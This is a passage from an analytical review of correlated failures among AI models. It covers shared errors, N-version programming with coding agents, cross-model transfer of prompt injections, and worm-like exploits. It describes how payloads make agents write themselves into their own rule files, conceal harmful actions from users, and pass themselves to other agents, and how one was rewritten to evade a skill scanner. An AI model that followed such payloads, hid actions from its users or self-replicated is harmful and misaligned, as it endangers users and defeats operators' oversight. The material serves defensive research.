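Both studies date from 2025 and used models that are now old. The same pattern appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach a correct majority on about 98% of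 questions.

All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time. Varying the models still helped in one sense, because at least one was right on the other 98.4%, but voting could not make use of this when the models that were right were in the minority.

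### Why models make the same mistakes

Researchers usually propose that models fail on the same inputs because of shared training data, similar training methods, and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. The evidence for these explanations is uneven.

Kim and colleagues found that on HuggingFace, models with the same base architecture agreed on their errors 7.6 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 points on HuggingFace but only 2.2 on Helm, and the effect was not statistically significant for the résumé ratings. The average pair on HuggingFace agreed nearly 30 points more often than chance, so most of the agreement is between models with no obvious connection.

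Training data could plausibly account for much of the rest, since many developers use the same public web pages, but this explanation is almost untested. Neither Kim's team nor Goel's compared models by training data, and companies seldom publish enough detail for anyone to do so.

There is more evidence about instruction tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests from examples. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among models without this training. They suggest that developers may have used similar sets of examples. They also compared a few models of about the same size before and after tuning. One of them, Falcon Mamba, processes text with a different architecture from the transformer that most language models use. The table gives κ for each pair:

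| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Every pair became more similar after tuning. Part of the increase may come from the measure itself, because κ also rises if two models become more confident in answers they already shared. The comparison involves only three model families.

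The table only partly supports Goel and colleagues' conclusion that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. Before tuning, the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different architectures, which suggests that their common origin mattered more. But after tuning, the Falcon transformer was more similar to Llama and Mistral, which are also transformers, than to Falcon Mamba. A different architecture may therefore provide some diversity, although one model with an unusual architecture is not enough to tell.

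Distillation is the least certain of the three. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting their results, but a developer can also train a model on another company's output. Kim and colleagues found one pair that may be an example. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Distillation could produce such a close match, but so could a common base model, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

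Another possible cause is the questions themselves. As models improve, they stop making careless mistakes, and the errors that remain may be on hard questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct than others. To test the role of difficulty, Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was only slightly higher for the hardest questions, so difficulty alone does not explain the trend.

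### The 1986 experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to coding agents, which write and test software. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex. Each model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, for a total of 69 programs.

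As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs, as Knight and Leveson had done.

Twenty-seven of the programs, more than half, never failed. The programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, mostly because of a single program with 10,469 failures. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

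The published totals exactly match a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on another 10. A majority vote among three programs would then fail only if the group included at least two of the 18 or both of the other two. That leaves 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups without a failure, which is the number Ron and colleagues report.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Two programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro had a different problem, which Ron and colleagues trace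 to an ambiguity about how to compare angles.

By the conditional probability discussed earlier, the agents' programs were less diverse than the students'. When one of the agents' programs failed, a second one chosen at random failed on the same input about 15% of the time, compared with about 2% in the 1986 counts. Joint failures were 3.7 times as common as independence predicted for the agents' programs and about ten times as common in 1986, but this comparison is misleading because it counts each input once, whether two programs fail on it or eighteen. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ for the agents' programs was about 0.38 on the 419 inputs and close to zero almost everywhere else.

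Voting also helped less than it had with the students' programs in 1986, when it reduced failures 19-fold. The average group of three failed on 131 inputs per million, about a third as many as the average single program. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, but much of the improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, the average single program would have failed on 173 inputs per million and the average group of three on 123, a reduction of less than 30%. Voting was most valuable as protection against picking a bad program by chance, since no group of three failed on more than 419 inputs per million.

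Changing the agent system made only a modest difference. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems. The figure for pairs written in different languages was also 55%. This agrees with the older experiments that Bishop reviewed, in which the choice of programming language had little to do with how often versions shared faults.

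The experiment used one problem and only one program for each combination of model and language, so a second run could give rather different counts. The problem is also well known among software researchers. If the training data included solutions to it, the models might have copied the same errors from them, and a new problem might produce fewer identical mistakes.

None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the 200 initial tests later failed, so on this problem a developer who used Codex alone would have done better than one who mixed all five systems and voted. But nobody knew that beforehand, and the initial tests did not reveal it because every admitted program had passed them.

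## How often a prompt injection that works on one model works on another

Shared errors on exam questions are only indirect evidence about prompt injections, so researchers also measure transfer directly. They collect payloads that have succeeded on one model, the source, and run them on other models, the targets. The results form a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each target. If 40 of 100 payloads collected on model A also work on model B, the entry in row A and column B is 40%. The diagonal entries give the share of payloads that work a second time on their own source.

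### Three meanings of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" for three different results. The narrowest is that the same text works on another model, which is the case the transfer fraction t describes.

In a looser sense, a template transfers if an attacker can change a few words and get a version that works on another model. This makes a mixed population easier to attack. With separate versions for nine models, each version could still spread only among agents running the model it was written for, but an attacker might combine several versions in one text, much as the Nimda worm carried several exploits.

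An attacking system can also transfer to other models, even if it writes a new text for each target. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacking model trained against one strong model also succeeded against six others not used in its training.

The matrices below concern the transfer of unchanged texts.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a three-week public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to take control of agents running on 13 models. In the contest's 41 scenarios, agents used tools such as email, worked on code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack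 succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then gave the user an answer that concealed it.

The participants made 8,648 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Dziemian and colleagues then selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and replayed them on all 13 models and two others. Four models that cannot process images received only 2,449 of these attacks. The table gives the main results.

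| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least about 50% (repeat) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

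Attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and at least 95 of them failed on every closed model (one whose developer does not publish its weights).

Averages over the whole collection are less informative because most of the attacks came from weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 and Opus 44. On average, 53% of all the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus. The 2.5% overstates transfer to Opus because it includes Opus's own attacks. It corresponds to about 67 successes. If half of the 44 Opus attacks worked again, they would account for 22 of these, and the success rate of attacks from other models would be about 1.7%.

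The matrix counts an attack as successful only if the agent also conceals it from the user. This makes the matrix less suitable for predicting spread, because an agent can tell its user about a suspicious instruction and still pass it on. When Opus carried out the harmful action, it concealed the attack only 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published rates therefore understate how often models carried out the harmful action, particularly for Opus.

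### Attacks that fail on their own source

Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on it. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, similar to the rate on several weaker models.

One reason is that a language model normally generates text partly at random, so it can respond differently to the same input. Some scenarios also used one language model to simulate the output of tools and another to judge whether the agent had concealed the attack, and either could change the result.

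Selection makes the problem worse, because participants could try an attack repeatedly and submit it for judging after seeing it work. A payload that works one time in five can enter the collection after one lucky attempt, but will usually fail when someone repeats it.

The value of t is therefore a matrix entry divided by the rate at which the same payloads work again on the model they were collected on. Suppose that payloads collected on model A work 20% of the time on model B and 50% of the time when repeated on A. The entry for A and B is 20%, and t is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If half of the Opus attacks worked again on Opus, the entries of 44% and 81% correspond to t values of 0.88 and 1.62. If 70% worked again, the values are 0.63 and 1.16. A t above 1 means that payloads work more often on the other model than on the one they were made for.

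An operator can avoid calculating the ratio t by multiplying the matrix entry by k, the number of agents each infected agent reaches. This equals R0·t because R0 already includes the success rate on the source. Multiplying R0 by the matrix entry would count the payload's unreliability twice and make a mixed population look safer than it is.

Each replay was also a single attempt, so an entry of 44% for the Opus attacks could mean that every payload works 44% of the time, or that about 19 of them always work and the other 25 never do. The second possibility is worse for the defender, because an attacker who tests payloads in advance can choose one of the 19.

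The small number of attacks also makes these rates imprecise. If the true success rate of the Opus attacks on some target were 50%, the measured rate in a sample of 44 could be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

### Uneven effort and reused attacks

Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues still think the differences in success rate mainly reflect the models. The contest hid the models' names, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates.

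Reuse is a more serious problem for measuring transfer. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the figures. The Opus row may be the most affected. If someone finds a payload that works on a weaker model and then succeeds with it on Opus, it enters the collection as an Opus attack, although its author already knew that it worked elsewhere. This could account for some of the apparent strength of attacks on Opus.

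The contest also provides evidence that templates transfer. Dziemian and colleagues used software to compare the wording of the successful attacks and found 63 nearly identical ones, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. One participant wrote all 63, and each presented the agent's situation as a simulation. But the group includes only successful attacks, so we don't know how often the template failed. The finding also doesn't show that any single text worked on all nine models.

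The attackers had other advantages too. They could read the agent's whole conversation before writing the injection, and the organisers asked companies to turn off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one chance. The transfer rates may not be an upper bound, because t is a ratio and easier conditions can raise both its numerator and its denominator.

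### Whether weaknesses are nested

If weaknesses are nested, every payload that works on a robust model also works on all less robust ones. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, comes close to saying this, writing that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes the more cautious claim that attacks on robust models are particularly likely to transfer to weaker ones, "but not the other way around".

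The Opus results support a weaker version of the claim. Payloads that worked on Opus succeeded far more often on other models than ordinary attempts, which succeeded at most 8.5% of the time. But more than half of the Opus payloads failed on the model where they did worst.

The failure of all 276 Qwen attacks on Opus is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one attempt in 200 succeeded on Opus during the contest. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-four chance of all 276 failing even if success on Qwen had no connection with success on Opus.

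A better test is to give every model the same attacks. *It's a TRAP!* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that browse the web. It tested 630 combinations of task and injection on copies of six popular websites. The injections were placed in text that ordinary users could edit, such as a profile or the location of a calendar event. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

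The next table gives the percentage of each source's successful injections that also worked on each target. The numbers in brackets are successes out of 630, some reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Source | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (80) | – | 90.0 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 73.8 |
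| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (128) | 56.2 | – | 71.9 | 69.5 | 83.6 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (192) | 32.8 | 47.9 | – | 59.9 | 76.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (171) | 38.0 | 52.0 | 67.3 | – | 76.0 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (273) | 26.0 | 39.2 | 53.5 | 47.6 | – | 29.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (104) | 56.7 | 77.9 | 72.1 | 68.3 | 76.9 | – |

Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the injections that break the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that break weaker ones.

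The difference between the two directions is not by itself evidence for this. About 71 injections worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which is 89% of the 80 that worked on GPT-5 but only 26% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Any overlap between sets of such different sizes would produce the same imbalance, as Littlewood and Miller's formula implies.

The size of the overlap is better evidence. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 shared about 70 successes, twice the number expected if success on one model were independent of success on the other. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 shared 72, compared with about 16 expected under independence.

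Some of this overlap comes from the way the injections appeared on the page. Buttons were used in 77 of the 80 successful injections on GPT-5 and 113 of the 128 on Claude. If half of all the injections used buttons, this shared weakness would raise the expected overlap from 16 to about 28. That is still well below the observed overlap of 72, so the two models probably shared other weaknesses.

Not every injection that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models, though. Of the 80 that did work on GPT-5, about 21 failed on Llama 4 Maverick and 17 failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Based on the published figures, anywhere from 10 to 59 could have worked on all five other models.

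Llama 4 Maverick's results also show why ranking models by attack success rate alone is risky. Injections worked on it only 17% of the time, the second-lowest rate of the six models. But it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks when there was no attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5. Some injections may have failed because the agent was not capable enough to follow them, rather than because it resisted them.

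Other studies have found payloads that transfer from weaker models to stronger ones. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested injections that tell an AI reviewer to give a scientific paper a higher score. Injections tuned on GPT-5 raised its scores by 2.23 points and two other models' scores by 2.19 and 2.72. Blunt commands tuned on another model raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15. These results fit nesting, but role-play prompts tuned on Gemini 2.5 Pro raised GPT-5's scores by 1.04, so the style of the payload mattered as well as the strength of the model it was tuned on.

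*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar exception with conversations designed to make a model break its safety rules. Conversations that worked on weaker open models often failed on the largest one, but some developed on an open model had high success rates on closed frontier models. These results are only indirect evidence about hostile documents because the conversations were not prompt injections.

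Nesting therefore seems to be a common tendency with many exceptions. A later section considers how it should affect an operator's choice of models.

### Resemblance within model families

Models from one developer often have similar training, so payloads might transfer between them more easily. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports evidence of this from an earlier Gray Swan contest, which had 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. When the researchers replayed successful attacks, related models, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to have similar weaknesses.

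In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models. Gray Swan puts the success rates in the contest itself much lower, at 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model. The contest included attacks that the user typed directly to the agent, so the transfer range does not apply to prompt injections alone.

One template from the 2025 contest gives a rough idea of how much success rates differ between model families. With only the harmful request changed, it worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Gemini models and in 33% on Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from other companies.

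The two later matrices support the idea less. In the 2026 contest, among attacks collected on other models, only those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is in the same family as Opus, succeeded against Opus more than 10% of the time. But Sonnet was also the second most robust model, which could explain the result equally well. Attacks collected on Claude Haiku 4.5, also in that family, succeeded no more than 10% of the time.

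In the web-agent study, about three times as many injections worked on both OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, as would be expected if the models' weaknesses were independent. For GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, the overlap was more than four times what independence would predict. Knowing that two models come from the same company is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether they share weaknesses.

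The clearest pattern by model family comes from smaller and older models. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) took prompts that worked on Qwen2.5 and tried them on four other models. Human experts wrote some of the prompts, and an algorithm produced others by adjusting a string of text until Qwen2.5 obeyed it.

| Type of prompt | Qwen2.5 (source) | Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
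|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human experts | 73% | 59% | 33% | 19% | 0% |
| Optimised by an algorithm | 59% | 21% | 7% | 6% | 0.7% |

For the human prompts, t is 0.81 on the older Qwen model and 0.45 or less on the others. For the optimised strings, t is 0.35 on the older Qwen model and about 0.1 or less on the others.

The format in which models receive conversations may explain why some injections work only on models from the same family. Developers train each model to recognise particular markers that separate the user's words from other text, and related models may use similar markers. *ChatInject* (2025) found that injections imitating these markers worked better when the imitation was closer to the target's own format. This explanation does not apply to injections written in ordinary prose.

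### Where transfer was poor

Payloads fitted closely to one model often fail on others. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised strings on the small open model Qwen3-4B and ran them unchanged on seven other models. One set of strings was specific to a single task and the other meant to work on many.

The task-specific strings worked 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. The general strings worked 47.5% and 36.0% of the time. Both sets worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the general strings worked 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within the Qwen family, t was therefore about 0.40 for the task-specific strings and 0.76 for the general ones. It was below 0.05 for both sets on the GPT and Claude models.

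The software around a model can also make a payload harder to transfer. *QueryIPI* (2025) tested an attack on five simulated coding agents and then changed the models they ran on. After the change, the attack's success rate averaged 26%, but on the simulated Copilot it fell from 85% to almost zero. The researchers think the original payload depended on how one model read Copilot's unusual list of tools, which ran all the descriptions together in a single line.

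Transfer rates also depend on the type of attack. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) studied requests that appear to ask only for useful features but lead a model to write insecure code. One type, which relied on constraints on how to write the code, transferred from DeepSeek-V3.2 to other models only 5.0% to 15.8% of the time. Another, which made the model choose between usefulness and security, transferred much more consistently. Most models probably prefer to be useful, but they may interpret coding constraints differently.

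These results show that low values of t are possible. But an attacker who knows a population is mixed has no reason to use a payload fitted to one model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested harmful instructions hidden in skills, the files that teach an agent how to do a particular task. The instructions succeeded 79% to 97% of the time on models other than the one used to develop them.

Current models also differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection, which would help the same attacker. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from July 2026, in which attackers had fifteen attempts per case. They succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures do not measure transfer, and they come from the developer of the best-performing model. If they are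 roughly right, whether an injection transfers between such models will still depend heavily on which model it worked on first.

### Measured values in the spread formula

The next table shows how these differences affect the spread of an exploit, using the formula in M and t from the section on how a mix changes that spread. It sets R0 to 4 and assumes that the measured t applies equally to every model other than the source. The web-agent percentages can serve as values of t because Korgul and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

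| Payloads and source | t | R with 2 models | R with 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings from Qwen3-4B, on GPT and Claude models | 0.04 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Human prompts from Qwen2.5, on Llama 3 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Web injections from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Web injections from GPT-5 | 0.83 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Five equally common models would be enough to stop the optimised strings. Adding more models would not stop the other three, because their t is above 0.25. At an R0 of 2, the limit on t rises to 0.5, and six models would stop payloads like those from DeepSeek-R1, but those from GPT-5 would still spread however many models the operator added.

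Replacing some Opus agents with other models could even help the Opus attacks spread. Suppose a payload works 50% of the time on Opus and 60% of the time on other models, which is within the measured range. If each infected agent reaches eight others, R is 4 in a population that runs only Opus and 4.6 in one split equally among Opus and three other models.

By contrast, a payload from Qwen3 VL that does not work on Opus spreads less as agents are switched to Opus. If its R0 is 4 among Qwen agents, switching half of them to Opus reduces R to 2, and switching all of them stops the payload completely.

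None of these studies tested whether the agent would also pass the payload on. If agents on the source model always copied a payload correctly and agents on other models did so 60% of the time, a measured t of 0.39 would give an effective t for spreading of about 0.23. At an R0 of 4, that is just low enough for a large number of models to stop the exploit.

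## Spreading experiments with different host models and system prompts

A host must do three things to spread an exploit. First, it must follow the payload instead of ignoring or reporting it. Second, it must keep the payload, because many agents begin each session with an empty context and remember only what they saved to a file. Third, it must pass on a copy that still works. If the host fails at any step, that branch of the outbreak ends.

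The transfer tests covered only the first step. Three 2026 studies followed payloads through all the steps on several host models, and two of those studies also changed the system prompt.

### How the experiments worked

Zhang and colleagues ran their exploit, AgentWorm, on unmodified copies of OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds a file of operating rules to an agent's system prompt at the start of every session, and the agent can edit this file. AgentWorm gets the agent to copy the payload into the file. From then on, the model treats the payload as if the operator had written it. The agent carries out the payload's harmful task whenever it restarts and sends the exploit to other agents when it replies in a shared channel.

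An infected agent could reach others by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill package from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or pasting the instructions directly into a message. Zhang and colleagues combined each of these three routes with three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker. They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

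*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested assistants that had no direct contact. Each worked for one person and read or wrote documents only when that person asked. A poisoned document placed the attack in an assistant's memory, the assistant reproduced it in a later document, and a colleague's assistant read that document. Because assistants tend to paraphrase what they remember, the attack also included an instruction to send every new document to an outside service, where the attacker's software inserted a clean copy of the attack.

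The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and social settings with 3 to 12 assistants each. They ran every simulation twice on each of four models, starting from one poisoned document. They also ran three larger simulations once on each model, with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents.

*Mind Viruses* used two settings. In one, six coding agents worked on a shared project, and one of them started with the payload in its system prompt and could only send messages. In the other, an infected agent had a short conversation with a clean one. The researchers then erased the conversation and had any newly infected agent talk to others, so the payload survived only if the agent had saved it to a file.

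To find payloads that spread well, the researchers had a language model rewrite the most successful ones over many generations. Some payloads carried a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. Others carried an action, such as deleting files or running an installation script from an unknown source.

### Differences between host models

AgentWorm succeeded in 63% of trials. The table breaks this down by model and route. The last column gives the share of trials in which the agent passed the exploit on, whether or not it carried out the harmful task.

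| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 55% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 73% |

The models differed much more on some routes than on others. GLM-5 resisted most web pages and direct messages but followed instructions in a skill package nearly as often as Minimax did. Only Kimi resisted skill packages much, and they still succeeded on it more than half the time.

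The benefit of mixing models therefore depends on the route. Suppose each agent has five contacts per cycle and an operator replaces a population running only Minimax with an even mix of all five models. For direct messages, the average success rate falls from 96% to 55%, so R falls from 4.8 to about 2.8. For skill packages, the success rate falls only from 91% to 82%, and R from about 4.6 to 4.1. An attacker who knows the population is mixed would choose the skill package.

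Zhang and colleagues conclude that success does not depend on the harmful task, because the average success rates for the three tasks were fairly close, at 57% to 69%. But the differences between tasks were larger within individual models. On the web route, the task that wasted resources succeeded 42% of the time on Minimax and 88% on DeepSeek, while the task that fetched further orders succeeded 90% of the time on Minimax and 60% on DeepSeek. Mixing the models helps here because each was much weaker against a different task. With five contacts, an attacker who picked the better task could reach an R of 4.5 in a Minimax population or 4.4 in a DeepSeek population, but only about 3.8 in an even mix of the two, which is still high enough for the exploit to spread rapidly.

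Retrying also narrowed the relative gap between models in the trials, as the earlier calculation suggested. On the first attempt, AgentWorm succeeded 62% of the time on Minimax and 22% on Kimi, a ratio of 0.35. After up to three attempts, the rates were 84% and 40%, a ratio of 0.48.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also found large differences between models. In the next table, the second column is the chance that a clean assistant adopts the attacker's goal after reading an infected document. Continuation is the estimated chance that the longest chain in a simulation extends by one more hop, where a hop is the attack passing to another assistant.

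| Model | Adopts goal on reading | Continuation per hop | Agents reached, small simulations | Agents reached, large simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 71% | 38% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 84% | 47% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 93% | 85% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 98% | 90–100% |

Even on the most resistant model, an assistant that read an infected document usually adopted the attacker's goal. The models differed more in what they wrote afterwards. Averaged over the models, infected assistants reproduced the goal in 69% of the documents they wrote and included a word-for-word copy of the instruction for spreading it in 55%. Luna and Kimi did so about half as often, which left fewer infected documents in their populations for other assistants to find.

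Time and contact mattered a great deal in the large simulations. Luna had the lowest continuation rate, yet the attack reached most of its agents in a longer simulation that began with three poisoned documents. Infected documents also remained in circulation. In one simulation, a single document written by an assistant on DeepSeek-V4-Pro directly infected 14 others over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the same document could reinfect it.

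The researchers tuned the instructions separately for each model, so these results do not measure how well one attack works on different models. They had another AI system revise the instructions repeatedly, with some human guidance, until the attack passed through at least two assistants in succession. The effort varied greatly between models. The search against Luna took 4,002 test jobs. The researchers abandoned a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then the attack was reaching a second assistant in about a fifth of runs. They do not regard Grok as immune, since Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage.

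If each model in a population needed separate instructions, an attacker would have to search for each set. That might deter some attackers, but the attack could still spread once they had the instructions. The attacker's service already edits every document it receives, so it could presumably insert a version for each model.

### The AgentWorm projection

Zhang and colleagues' R0 values for AgentWorm include only the infections that one agent causes in a single cycle. Their model predicts that if operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, a Minimax population will approach its maximum level of infection within seven or eight cycles, and about 95% of a population running only Kimi will eventually be infected.

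An agent that has a 5% chance of being cleaned in each cycle stays infected for 20 cycles on average. At Minimax's R0 of 4.20, it would infect 84 others over that time, and the exploit can spread unless more than 98.8% of the population is immune. The lifetime figure of 32 mentioned earlier is lower because Zhang and colleagues convert the per-cycle numbers into continuous rates. In a continuous model, newly infected agents start infecting others before the cycle ends, so a lower infection rate produces the same growth. A lifetime figure of 32 implies a threshold of about 97%.

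Both calculations assume that an infected agent keeps meeting new agents. If it always had the same five contacts, it could infect at most those five, however long it stayed infected, and the threshold would be nearer 80%. Assistants that always read reports from the same few colleagues are closer to this case than agents in a large public channel are.

The projection also suggests that limiting contact is effective. At the average success rate of 63%, the exploit died out when each agent had one contact per cycle and operators cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle. With two contacts per cycle, it persisted despite the same cleaning.

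Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real channels are noisier than their test network and that people might notice an agent asking others to change their configuration. They expect a real outbreak to be slower.

### Payloads tested on other models

*Mind Viruses* gives more direct evidence of transfer, because the researchers tested payloads developed on one model against others. They evolved most of the action payloads on Claude Haiku 4.5, and these usually also worked on Gemini 3 Flash.

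Susceptibility varied widely among the other models and, as in the transfer matrices, a model's company did not reliably predict it. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, so t was close to 1 for this pair even though the models come from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as Haiku, was immune. Even when the researchers placed the payload in Sonnet's own instructions, Sonnet refused to spread it, deleted it and warned the other agent.

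The researchers also tried to evolve payloads against Sonnet itself and failed, even when the action was harmless, so its immunity was not just a result of using payloads made for another model. Both Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated self-replication as a reason to refuse. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's resistance began to weaken when the researchers replaced the agent's usual personality file with an empty one.

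GPT-5.4's results show that resistance can depend on what the payload asks for. In the coding team, it did not adopt the belief in AI supremacy, which spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5. The researchers had evolved that payload on Gemini, so a version tuned to GPT-5.4 might have done better. The evidence of resistance is stronger for Haiku, because attempts to evolve harmful beliefs directly on it always failed. A payload for stealing secrets also failed on Haiku after several attempts, though it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

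Payloads were also hard to keep intact. Those that carried a belief often became milder as agents restated them. One message about the rights of AI systems eventually became a general appeal to treat other agents with respect. The more durable payloads included an instruction to copy the text exactly.

The spread also depended on where the agent saved the copy. When it stored the payload in the personality file that OpenClaw-style agents load into their system prompt, 55% of its later encounters produced another infection, compared with 17% when it used some other file. Payloads in other files usually failed to spread because the agent did not mention them in its next session. To keep the exploit spreading, an agent needs about two encounters if the payload is in the personality file and about six if it is elsewhere.

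Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with different software around the model. They moved AgentWorm to Hermes Agent, an independently developed platform, and kept Minimax as the host model. Hermes scans skill packages before installation, and it blocked the original payloads every time. It also loads the full text of a skill only when the agent needs it, so the payload no longer runs automatically at startup.

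Zhang and colleagues rewrote the payloads to pass the scanner and wait for a suitable conversation. The new versions succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for skill packages on OpenClaw. Splitting a population between the two platforms would have stopped the original skill-package payloads from crossing to Hermes, but not an attacker who prepared for both. The researchers did not test whether the rewritten payloads could also infect OpenClaw agents, so their results don't show whether a single text could spread through the whole population.

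### Personalities, tasks and distrust

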